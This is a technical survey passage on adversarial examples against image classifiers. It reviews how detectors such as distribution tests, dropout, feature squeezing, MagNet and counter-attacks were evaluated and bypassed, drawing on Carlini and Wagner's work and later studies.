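Suppose an altered image has logits of 2.5 for cat, 2 for dog and 3 for frog, and the target is frog. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the extra output is (0.5 + 1) × 3 = 4.5, which is higher than frog's 3. If the attack lowers the detector's logit to −0.1, the extra output falls to 2.7 and frog has the highest output. The attack can therefore use G in place of the classifier's logits, with no other change. Any example that G assigns to the target class fools the classifier and passes the detector. The construction requires the largest logit to be positive, because a negative one would reverse the comparison.

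Carlini and Wagner chose this form of G from many possible ones because it is mostly linear, so a single value of the trade-off constant c can suit the whole search. They had preferred logits to probabilities in 2016 for the same reason. In their slides for a talk on the study, they describe the general approach more simply, as adding a term for the detector's loss to the distance and the classifier's loss, then minimising the sum.

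With G, the attack succeeded every time against Gong's detector. Evading Metzen's detector raised the mean distance on CIFAR-10 by 34%, but the change was still only about one brightness step per value.

An attacker with limited knowledge did almost as well. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one protected network on each half, and attacked one using only the other. With the Grosse detector, 98% of the examples transferred, at a mean distance of 5.3. Without the detector, the same share transferred at 5.1. Making the examples transfer more than doubled the distance in both cases, while the detector added only 4%. For two detectors of Metzen's type, 84% of low-confidence examples transferred when the attacker knew the classifier. Raising the confidence parameter κ increased that share to 98% and the distance by 28%.

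Carlini and Wagner judged that detectors built from neural networks were the least effective. They argued that since adversarial examples can fool a classifier, it is not surprising that they can fool a classifier and a detector together.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of images varies, called components, and orders them from greatest variance to least. Hendrycks and Gimpel had observed that adversarial examples put more weight than natural images on the later components, where natural images vary little.

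Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern on MNIST and looked for its cause. The pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always black. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. The L2 attack doesn't avoid the border, so it brightens some of those pixels slightly. Natural variation there is close to zero, so the smoothness bound doesn't hide the change.

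The difference came from the dataset. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, the same comparison showed no detectable difference. On MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by changing only the first k components. In their slides, Carlini and Wagner conclude from this case that researchers should separate the artefacts of one attack from properties that all adversarial examples share.

Arjun Nitin Bhagoji and colleagues used principal components to restrict the attacker rather than to detect adversarial examples. Their classifier receives only the first K components of an image, so changes to the others have no effect. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such networks on MNIST, with K between 9 and 784. The hardest to attack used 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the network that used all 784.

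The apparent gain came from comparing one weak network with another. An unprotected convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, was both more accurate and harder to fool than the best of the 26. The Bhagoji design can't use a convolutional network because the components don't preserve the positions of the pixels. To separate the effect of the components from that of the design, Carlini and Wagner also tested a variant that reduces each image to K components, converts it back into an image and passes it to a convolutional network. This variant was no harder to fool than the same kind of network working on the original images.

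Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied principal component analysis to a classifier's inner layers. Each layer has its own simple linear detector, and the system accepts an image only if every detector does. On ImageNet, the first detector caught 80% of adversarial examples from the older L-BFGS attack with no false positives. With examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first detector flagged 37% of natural MNIST images and 40% of natural CIFAR-10 images. Adding detectors raises the false-positive rate, because any one of them can reject an image. If five independent detectors each flagged 37% of natural images, together they would flag 90%. The full systems had false-positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

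Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet, the dataset Li and Li had designed the method for. They argued that ImageNet classifiers are easier to attack. Attacks on these classifiers do succeed with smaller distortions, but a larger image might still give a detector more evidence of an attack.

### Distribution tests

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test with an easier task. The defender has one set of images known to be natural and a second set that is either all natural or all adversarial, and has to decide which. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many functions over the two sets and takes the largest difference:

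$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{f}\;\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)]-\mathbb{E}[f(Y)]\,\big|$$

A kernel, which measures how similar two images are, determines which functions f the test considers. Grosse and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. With unlimited data, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

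Two sets of natural images differ by chance when data is limited, so the defender uses a permutation test. After measuring the discrepancy between the two sets being compared, the defender pools the images, shuffles them, splits them into two sets and measures again. The defender repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the original. A p-value below 5% counts as detection.

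The test failed against zero-knowledge examples. Carlini and Wagner got p-values above 5% with 100 MNIST images and with up to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The smoothness bound helps explain this. With a Gaussian kernel, replacing each natural image with its adversarial version changes the discrepancy by at most the average perturbation size divided by h. Suppose h is 20 and two natural images are typically 20 apart. Perturbations of 0.17 can then produce a discrepancy of at most 0.0085. Two random sets of 100 natural images would differ by about 0.09, roughly ten times as much, and two sets of 10,000 by about 0.009. Perturbations in different directions also partly cancel in the average, so the actual discrepancy is probably well below the bound.

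Another possible reason is that the natural set contained the originals of the adversarial images, though Carlini and Wagner did not specify whether it did. Including them would make the two sets more alike than independent sets, and the test would be less likely to find a difference.

Reuben Feinman and colleagues applied a similar idea to single images, using deep features instead of pixels. Their kernel density score measures how close an image is to the training images of its predicted class t:

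$$\text{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, X_t is the set of training images with label t, and σ sets the scale. A training image with identical features contributes 1 to the sum, one at a distance of σ contributes 0.37, and one at 3σ contributes 0.0001. The detector flags images with low scores. The formula printed in the 2017 study lacks the minus sign, and without it the score would rise as an image moved away from the training data.

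The detector worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of adversarial examples as more natural than the photographs they came from. Deep features gave the detector a larger change to measure, but for most examples the change raised the score instead of lowering it. A perturbation of less than one brightness step per value had moved the features from where they started in the original class to a denser part of the target class.

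To evade the detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x')+\ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log \text{KDE}(x')-\epsilon,\;0\big)$$

The term ℓ is the usual classifier loss. Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median of −log KDE over the training images, so ℓ₂ reaches zero only when the example's estimated density is at least as high as that of half the training images. They ran the ordinary attack first and used its result as the starting point for the new problem, which let them choose a separate c for each stage. To save time, they estimated the density from 100 random training images.

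The mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. This increase probably overstates how much protection the detector gives. A detector that flagged every image below the median would reject half of all natural images. If the false-positive rate were 1%, an attacker's image would only need to score higher than the lowest 1% of natural images. The detector's exact training data didn't matter much. An attacker who estimated the density from 5% of the data succeeded at the same distance against a defender who used the other 95%.

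Carlini and Wagner suggested that kernel density did better on MNIST because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images closest to it. Earlier work had found that similar classifiers protected MNIST well.

### Randomisation and blurring

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a network. They keep it on after training and run the same image through the network many times. A natural image should get much the same answer each time, while the answers for an adversarial example may vary. The detector measures that variation as

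$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2-\Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

where F_r(x) is the list of probabilities from run r, and L is here the number of runs. Carlini and Wagner used 30. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. If half the runs give 100% to cat and the other half give 100% to dog, U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The detector flags an image when U exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.02 on MNIST, it caught 96% of the examples from fast gradient sign and JSMA and had a false-positive rate below 1%.

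It also detected 95% of the examples from the zero-knowledge L2 attack on CIFAR-10, more than any other detector. An attack with κ = 0 stops as soon as the target class has the highest score, so even a small change to the network can restore the original label.

Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector with the combined classifier that had worked before, replacing the detector's logit with U(x) − τ. The detector still caught 60% of the examples. An evaluator who stopped there might have concluded that it could withstand an adaptive attack.

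The failure occurred because U was calculated from probabilities, whose gradients almost vanish when a network is confident, as they did on the distilled networks. For the image that half the runs confidently label a cat and the other half a dog, U is far above the threshold, but its gradient is almost zero. The gradient is much larger near a tie between the classes, so no single value of c works in both cases.

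For their second attempt, Carlini and Wagner left U out of the objective. They fixed K random choices of which units to switch off, which gave them K ordinary networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K, and added up the usual loss over all of them:

$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_j(x')_i-Z_j(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

If an image makes all K networks choose the target, most other random versions will probably choose it too, so U will be small. In the Carlini and Wagner slides, this is the expected loss over the network's randomness. The loss uses logits, so its gradients remain useful even when a network is confident.

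This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes. On CIFAR-10 the mean distance was 1.1, about five times the distance without the detector. This is a change of about five brightness steps per value, which was still invisible. On MNIST the mean distance was 3.68. The study describes this as the largest distance required by any of the ten detectors, but it also reports 3.81 for kernel density.

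The increase in distance is similar to the increase needed for transfer. An example has to be less specific to one network if it must fool many random versions of that network, or a network the attacker can't see. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples required about four times the distance of ordinary ones. When Carlini and Wagner tested transfer between two dropout networks on MNIST, 90% of the adaptive examples worked on the second network, and 98% did after a 15% increase in distance. They considered dropout the only detector they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

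Li and Li's second proposal was to replace each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it before classifying the image. On MNIST, this blurring removed the wrong label from 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples. An attacker who doesn't know about the blur can still defeat it by raising κ, but the examples must then be about three times as far from the original images. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attack that takes the blur into account. Averaging over 3×3 blocks is the same operation as an additional convolutional layer, so they treated the blur as the network's first layer and ran the usual attack. The mean distance did not increase.

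Dropout and blurring both disturb examples that have only just crossed the decision boundary. Only dropout still made the attack harder once the attacker adapted, because an attacker can include a fixed blur exactly but has to allow for the many random networks that dropout can produce.

### What ten failures can establish

Carlini and Wagner reported that five of the ten methods made the networks no more robust to an attacker who knew about them, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets. They concluded that none could withstand an adaptive attack, and that researchers did not yet know of any inherent property that sets adversarial examples apart from natural images.

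Carlini and Wagner make a strong case that these detectors' inventors had not tested them hard enough. Most had relied on fast gradient sign or JSMA, and good results against those attacks often did not carry over to the L2 attack. Results on MNIST were also poor predictors of results on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing on more than one dataset and reporting at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, though they did not report that rate for most of their own results.

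The failure of these ten detectors does not show that every detector must fail. Carlini and Wagner chose them because they were the earliest, so later designs could avoid the same weaknesses. The tests used two datasets of small images, and some of the detectors were rebuilt versions that may have performed worse than the originals.

The defeated detectors also differed greatly in how much distance the adaptive attacks added. The attack on the blur needed no extra distance, while those on dropout and kernel density nearly doubled the distance on MNIST and produced changes that people might notice. Each of these distances is only an upper bound, since a better adaptive attack might need less. The first attempt against dropout shows how much the result can depend on the choice of loss.

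### A reply on distribution tests

Carlini and Wagner argued that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification", because even maximum mean discrepancy, one of the most powerful, had failed. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, replied that the earlier work had used a poor version of the test. They reproduced the failure of the Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-10 and identified three problems.

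The Gaussian kernel compares pixels without giving extra weight to the places where natural and adversarial images differ. Earlier researchers also had not tuned its bandwidth to maximize the test's sensitivity. Both problems lower the detection rate.

A permutation test also assumes independent samples, and adversarial examples may not be independent, since an attacker might make several from one photograph. Dependence can make the test raise too many false alarms, so an alarm may be unreliable, but it doesn't explain why the 2017 test raised no alarms.

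Gao and colleagues built a new kernel from deep features:

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,y)+\epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y)$$

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the deep features matter. The method uses part of the data to look for values of ε₀ and the two bandwidths that make the squared discrepancy large compared with its standard deviation, and then tests the rest of the data. Instead of shuffling, it uses the wild bootstrap, which allows for dependence between samples by multiplying the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are correlated from one sample to the next. The method is called SAMMD, for "semantic-aware" MMD.

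On sets of 500 images, SAMMD had the highest detection rate of the tests compared for each of six attacks, and its false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%. Natural and adversarial images differed more in the network's last convolutional block and second-to-last layer than in the earlier convolutional blocks, as would be expected if successive layers magnify a small change.

One of the six attacks was called CW, but it was not the minimum-distance attack that Carlini and Wagner had used. Gao and colleagues limited how much every attack could change each pixel value, with limits from 6 to 20 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, changes of that size can have an L2 norm of up to 1.3 at the lower limit and 4.3 at the upper one, compared with 0.17 in the 2017 study. The comparison shows that SAMMD is a much better test than the Gaussian version at equal attack strength, but not that it would catch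 the smaller perturbations that the 2017 test missed. The result also doesn't really contradict the 2017 conclusion, since a deep kernel trained on the incoming data is a significant modification.

Gao and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. When the attack lowered the test statistic while raising the classifier's loss, only 61% of its examples fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and SAMMD still detected them. They aimed the attack at a version of the test with fixed settings, on the grounds that the real one adapts to each new set. They did not test whether an attacker could imitate that adaptation.

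### Smaller sets and smaller changes

A test on 500 images is of limited use to a defender who needs an early warning. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that SAMMD's detection rate fell from 91% with sets of 100 adversarial images to 59% with sets of 20. They attributed this to the test's use of maximum mean discrepancy, which is most sensitive to a shift in the average of the features, whereas adversarial examples may change how widely the features spread.

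USAD combines two other statistics. The first, variance discrepancy, compares the spread of the deep features in the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its images. If the average similarity is 0.7 for the natural set and 0.5 for the incoming one, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and the statistic is the square of the difference, 0.04. For the second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, USAD adds slight random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets.

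Zhou and colleagues ran most of their attacks, including the one they labelled CW, for five steps within a fixed limit. The table gives the share of 50-image CIFAR-10 sets detected when every image was adversarial. The intended false-alarm rate was 5%.

| Limit per value, in brightness steps | Largest possible L2 | SAMMD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 14.7% | 52.8% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 13.9% | 85.0% |
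| 3 | 0.65 | 30.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 47.8% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.74 | 94.8% | 100% |

For this kind of attack, smaller perturbations are harder to detect, even with deep features. USAD is far more sensitive than SAMMD, but it misses almost half of the sets at the smallest limit, where the perturbations are about as large as those of the original L2 attack.

An attacker can also avoid detection by mixing adversarial images with natural ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with another fixed-limit attack, which allowed changes of up to 8 steps. When 10% of the images were adversarial, USAD detected 65% of sets of 50 and 96% of sets of 1,000. When 2% were adversarial, it detected at most about 11% of the sets, whatever their size. By their analysis, halving the adversarial share roughly quadruples the data the defender needs, including natural images for comparison.

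An ordinary change in the data can also trigger the test. When Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of natural photographs, as the incoming data, the two statistics flagged 9.8% and 7.8% of the sets instead of the intended 5%.

One experiment used an attack closer to the original Carlini-Wagner attack. It minimises L2 distance with Adam and the tanh substitution, sets κ to 0, and adds a term for evading the detector. USAD flagged 44.8% of the 50-image sets, while a recent detector that tests images one at a time detected none of the examples. However, the attack ran for only 200 steps with c fixed at 0.01, and Zhou and colleagues did not report how often it fooled the classifier.

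The mean distance was 0.072, less than half the 0.17 in the 2017 study. A value of c that small is usually enough only for images that are already near the boundary or whose margin falls steeply. The average may therefore come from unusually easy images or include images that never crossed the boundary. A change of that size, spread evenly, would be about a third of a brightness step per value, so saving the image as an ordinary file would erase it.

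## Closeness to the boundary as a signal, and attacks that go further past it, 2017 to 2026

An adversarial example made with κ = 0 lies at the decision boundary, so almost any further disturbance has a good chance of sending it back across. Most natural images are farther from the boundary and keep their labels when disturbed slightly. A defender can therefore look for adversarial examples by disturbing the input, classifying it again and checking whether the label changes, without measuring the adversarial perturbation. The dropout and mean-blur detectors of 2017 worked against low-confidence examples for this reason.

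The argument applies especially well to minimum-norm attacks, because the more thoroughly an attack minimises the distance from the original input, the closer its result lies to the boundary and the easier it is to move across it.

### Noise in the two-pixel example

In the two-pixel example, the natural image is 0.3 from the boundary. Suppose a defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and that part also has a standard deviation of 0.1. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, an image at distance d from the boundary changes label with probability Φ(−d/0.1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

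The last column of the table assumes that the defender draws the noise 20 times and flags the image if its label changes at least once.

| Image | Distance moved | Distance from the boundary | Label changes, per draw | Flagged after 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 0 | 0.3 | 0.13% | 2.7% |
| κ = 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 50% | over 99.99% |
| κ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.3% | 37% |
| κ = 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.13% | 2.7% |
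| κ = 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.003% | 0.06% |

The detector is nearly perfect at κ = 0 and useless at κ = 1.5, where the adversarial example is as far from the boundary as the natural image is. At κ = 2, it rates the adversarial example as less suspicious than the natural image.

More draws help only at intermediate values of κ. With 200 draws and a rule that flags an image once two draws have changed its label, the detector catches 94% of the κ = 1 examples and flags 3% of the natural images. No number of draws helps at κ = 1.5, because each draw is as likely to change the label of a natural image as that of an adversarial example.

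The value 1.5 is the natural image's own margin. For a linear classifier, an attacker who sets κ to that margin moves the image exactly twice the minimum distance. If real networks behaved the same way, evading a noise test would take only a small change to the image. On CIFAR-10, the 2016 average distortion for random targets would rise from 0.33 to 0.66, or about three brightness steps per value.

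A defender can add noise of greater total length to larger images without changing the labels of natural pictures. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per value has a total length of about 2.8 on a CIFAR-10 picture, but its component in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.05. If a natural picture is 0.17 from a flat boundary, this noise is 16 times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation but changes the label only 0.03% of the time. It would change the label of a κ = 0 example half the time. Real boundaries curve, so these figures are rough estimates.

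### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, replaced random noise with fixed simplifications of the image, which they called squeezers. They used three kinds:

- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds each pixel value to fewer levels. For i bits, it multiplies the value by 2^i − 1, rounds it to a whole number and divides by 2^i − 1 again.
- **Median smoothing** replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, usually 2×2.
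- **Non-local means** looks for similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them.

The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed version, and compares the two lists of probabilities:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_{s}\;\|F(x)-F(s(x))\|_1$$

where s ranges over the squeezers. The score is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 2 if the network moves from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another. Xu and colleagues set the threshold from natural images alone, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, so the detector needs no adversarial examples for training.

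In the two-pixel example, three-bit squeezing rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/7. The natural image (0.6, 0.7) becomes (0.57, 0.71), and the original class's lead falls from 1.5 to 1.43. The κ = 0 example (0.36, 0.52) becomes (0.43, 0.57), and the original class's lead rises from 0 to 0.43, which restores the original label. The κ = 1 example (0.2, 0.4) becomes (0.14, 0.43) and keeps the wrong label, with the target's lead growing from 1 to 1.14. The scores for the three inputs are 0.02, 0.21 and 0.05, respectively. Rounding pushed the κ = 0 example toward the original class by luck, but squeezing also has an advantage over noise on real images. An MNIST digit consists mostly of pixels near 0 or 1, and one-bit squeezing erases any change to them that does not cross 0.5.

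Squeezing restored the correct label to most examples from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. On CIFAR-10, 2×2 median smoothing raised the classifier's accuracy on them from zero to 83% or 87%, depending on the target class, but lowered its accuracy on natural images from 95% to 89%. That loss makes smoothing a poor defence by itself, but it matters less for detection because the detector uses the smoothed image only for comparison.

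The table gives the results for the best combination of squeezers on each dataset. The overall rate covers up to eleven attacks.

| Dataset | Threshold | False positives | All attacks caught | Carlini-Wagner L2 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 4.0% | 98% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 4.9% | 85% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 8.3% | 86% | 91% to 100% |

Each rate for a single attack was calculated from about 50 images. An earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini and Wagner's attacks. According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), the version of feature squeezing in that note used only smoothing.

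Older and cruder attacks escaped detection more often. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 21% of the fast gradient sign examples and 55% of those from its iterative version. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because these attacks make larger changes. That is consistent with the result for fast gradient sign, whose mean L2 distance was 0.86, but not with the result for the iterative attack. Its mean distance was 0.37, almost the same as the 0.36 of Carlini-Wagner examples aimed at the least likely class, all of which the detector caught. The targeted attack uses most of its distance to reach a distant class, whereas the iterative attack accepts any wrong class and keeps raising the loss after it has crossed the boundary. How far an example goes past the boundary may therefore affect detection more than its total distance from the original image.

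### A gap at κ = 0

Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing on high-confidence adversarial examples rather than the most fragile ones, even though the method depends on fragility. They adjusted the attacks to produce these examples because their networks were so confident about natural images (99% on average for MNIST, 92% for CIFAR-10 and 75% for ImageNet) that low-confidence examples would be easy to reject anyway. Sharma and Chen (2018) report in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* that the tests used κ = 10.

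The color-image detectors would probably miss many examples at κ = 0. Suppose the original class and the wrong class each have a probability of 50%, and squeezing raises the original class to 100%. The score is then |0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0| = 1, which is below the thresholds of 1.14 and 1.21. The detectors accept the image even though squeezing restores the original class, because the two probabilities were so close before squeezing. To exceed the CIFAR-10 threshold, the wrong class would need a probability of more than 57%, or a margin of about 0.28.

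A rule that rejects near-ties would close this gap, but it would also reject natural images that produce near-ties. It should reject few natural images on MNIST and more on ImageNet, where the classifier labelled only 68% of the photographs correctly. The rule is unnecessary on MNIST, because the threshold there is so low that almost any change in the probabilities raises an alarm.

### MagNet

Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed a similar test that learns its simplification from data. *MagNet* (2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trained on natural images so that it rebuilds those well. MagNet's detectors reject an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction, or if the classifier assigns different probabilities to the two. Its reformer then passes the reconstruction of each accepted image to the classifier in place of the original.

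A large perturbation takes the image far from anything MagNet's autoencoder can rebuild, so the detectors can reject it. A small one may pass the detectors, but reconstruction is likely to remove it or push the image back across the boundary. MagNet should therefore cope well with κ = 0 examples even when its detectors miss them. An attacker needs a change small enough to pass the detectors that still puts the image far enough past the boundary to survive reconstruction.

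Xu and colleagues compared MagNet's detectors with feature squeezing at equal false-positive rates, using the successful adversarial examples from all their attacks. On MNIST, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, MagNet caught 96% and feature squeezing 79%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.3%, MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing 62%. MagNet's autoencoders can rebuild digits almost perfectly but lose detail from photographs, which probably makes natural and adversarial reconstructions harder to tell apart. The comparison leaves out MagNet's reformer and doesn't give separate results for different values of κ.

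*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports adversarial examples that got past both parts of MagNet with only a slight increase in distortion.

### Attacking the input a second time

A counter-attack measures the distance to the boundary, which noise and squeezing estimate only indirectly. The defender attacks the incoming image and flags it if a very small perturbation changes its label. Worzyk and Kramer proposed this in 2018. In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020), Rottmann, Maag and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack as both the original attack and the counter-attack. They proved that, under certain conditions, the detector becomes perfect as the original attack runs for longer.

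The proof concerns the L2 attack with κ = 0 and has four steps:

1. A network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, divides the space of images into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are linear functions of the pixels.
2. With step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, gradient descent on the attack's objective approaches a stationary point, where the objective gives it no direction to move in. If the attack succeeds, this point x* must lie on the decision boundary, because the distance term would pull the image back from anywhere beyond it.
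3. The counter-attack starts from the final image x_k, which is close to x*. The loss is zero at x* and linear in each region around it, so every point with a positive loss lies uphill from x*. A small enough step downhill therefore can't take the image far from x*. The perturbation that the counter-attack finds is at most eight times the remaining distance between x_k and x*.
4. As the first attack runs for longer, this remaining distance shrinks to zero. A natural image is at some positive distance from the boundary, so eventually almost every natural image needs a larger perturbation than almost every adversarial one. The AUROC approaches 100%.

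Some of the proof's conditions are mild, such as the requirement that the loss has no region of zero gradient before the boundary, which holds for almost any trained network. Others are harder to satisfy. The stationary point must lie strictly inside the range of pixel values, but an MNIST digit has hundreds of pixels at exactly zero. The counter-attack's step size and penalty weight depend on the gradients near x* and on how close the first attack came to x*, which a defender doesn't know. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent with shrinking steps, but the usual attack runs Adam with a constant learning rate.

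Rounding pixel values to the levels an image file can store prevents an adversarial example's distance to the boundary from reaching zero in practice. Rounding changes each value by about 0.001 on average, and so moves the image by about 0.001 in any given direction. This is much smaller than the typical distance of 0.17 for natural CIFAR-10 images, so a detector should still work well on saved image files.

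Rottmann and colleagues checked the theory on a toy problem with two-dimensional points and a network of eight hidden units, where they could calculate the regions. After 2,048 steps of the first attack, the detector separated the two groups perfectly. They then moved to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with ordinary settings, running both attacks for 1,000 iterations. The table gives the AUROC for images altered by the L2 attack.

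| Norm used by the counter-attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 99.62% | 99.30% |
| L2 | 99.13% | 96.04% |
| L∞ | 96.81% | 94.55% |

The paper's highest figure, 99.73%, comes from an L∞ attack on ImageNet paired with an L0 counter-attack. When both the attack and the counter-attack were L2, on CIFAR-10, the most accurate threshold caught 96.1% of adversarial images and flagged 3.8% of natural ones. At those rates, if 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, about 2.5% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

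The counter-attack also often returns the image to its original class. It did so for 99.94% of images after an untargeted L2 attack on CIFAR-10. The share fell to 73% after a targeted attack, presumably because the nearest boundary may belong to a third class. Detection doesn't depend on recovering the original class, and Rottmann and colleagues found targeted examples even easier to detect.

The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. Running a thousand iterations for each of nine values of the trade-off constant c takes up to 18,000 passes through the network, while classifying an image takes one. A faster minimum-norm attack such as DDN might be enough, since the defender only needs to know whether the distance is unusually small.

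The proof no longer applies once κ is above zero. The attack then approaches a point where the target leads by κ, so running it longer doesn't shrink the distance back to the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the counter-attack would measure 0.2 at κ = 1 and 0.3 at κ = 1.5, and the second value is the same as for the natural image. Rottmann and colleagues left this case to future work and expected that the attack's efficiency would still leave a trace. That is plausible while κ is below the margins of natural images, but once κ matches them, the distance alone can't distinguish attacked images from natural ones.

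### Raising κ against feature squeezing

Sharma and Chen tested feature squeezing against attacks with increasing κ. They used the same networks, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, and attacked 100 random images from each dataset. The attack objective did not include the detector. Each cell gives the share of attempts that fooled the classifier and passed the detector, then the mean L2 distance. "Next" means the class numbered one above the correct one.

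| Dataset | κ | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0%, 1.96 | 0%, 2.75 | 0%, 3.21 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15%, 2.47 | 10%, 3.42 | 24%, 3.98 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64%, 3.02 | 67%, 3.97 | 91%, 4.81 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87%, 3.59 | 97%, 4.94 | 100%, 5.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32%, 0.27 | 0%, 0.37 | 0%, 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78%, 0.71 | 51%, 0.90 | 6%, 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96%, 1.42 | 98%, 1.95 | 94%, 2.13 |
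| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100%, 2.83 | 100%, 4.71 | 100%, 4.96 |

For targeted attacks, the results at κ = 10 agree with those of Xu and colleagues, but about a third of the untargeted CIFAR-10 examples already escaped detection. Xu and colleagues had not seen this weakness because they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack only with targets.

The thresholds help explain how large κ must be. When the network is almost certain of the wrong class, the score is about twice the probability that this class loses after squeezing. On MNIST, the class can lose at most 0.00145 without detection, so it must still lead by about 6.5 in the logits after squeezing. An example made with κ = 10 escapes only if squeezing reduces its lead by less than 3.5, while one made with κ = 40 can lose more than 33. On CIFAR-10, the wrong class needs to keep only 43% of the probability, but squeezing evidently reduces its lead much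 more there, since some examples with κ = 30 still failed to escape.

Transfer between networks is another measure of an example's robustness. In Carlini and Wagner's 2016 tests, almost all MNIST examples transferred to another ordinary network at κ = 20, and to a distilled network at κ = 40. Xu and colleagues took their MNIST network design from Carlini's published code, so the scales of κ should be roughly similar, but only 10% to 24% of examples passed the squeezing detector at κ = 20. Passing this detector requires an example to keep nearly all of its confidence, whereas transfer only requires it to keep the wrong label on another network.

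Sharma and Chen describe the distortion of the examples that evade detection as minimal. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10 at κ = 50, where targeted examples changed by about nine brightness steps per value. It is more doubtful for MNIST at κ = 40, where the change was about 45 steps for the next class and the distances were in or above the range where Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice. Raising κ from 10 to 50 on CIFAR-10 multiplied the distance by about five, a larger increase than the two-pixel example would suggest.

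A different kind of perturbation needs less confidence. Sharma and Chen also tested EAD, the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{x'}\; c\cdot f(x') + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2$$

The extra term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. On MNIST at κ = 20, 80% of untargeted EAD examples evaded the detector, compared with 15% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, although their L2 distance was only slightly larger, at 2.77. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.92, enough to move most pixels across the one-bit squeezer's cutoff at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks did about equally well from κ = 30 upwards, except when targeting the least likely class at κ = 30. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) extends the criticism of MagNet to L1-based attacks.

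### Local intrinsic dimensionality

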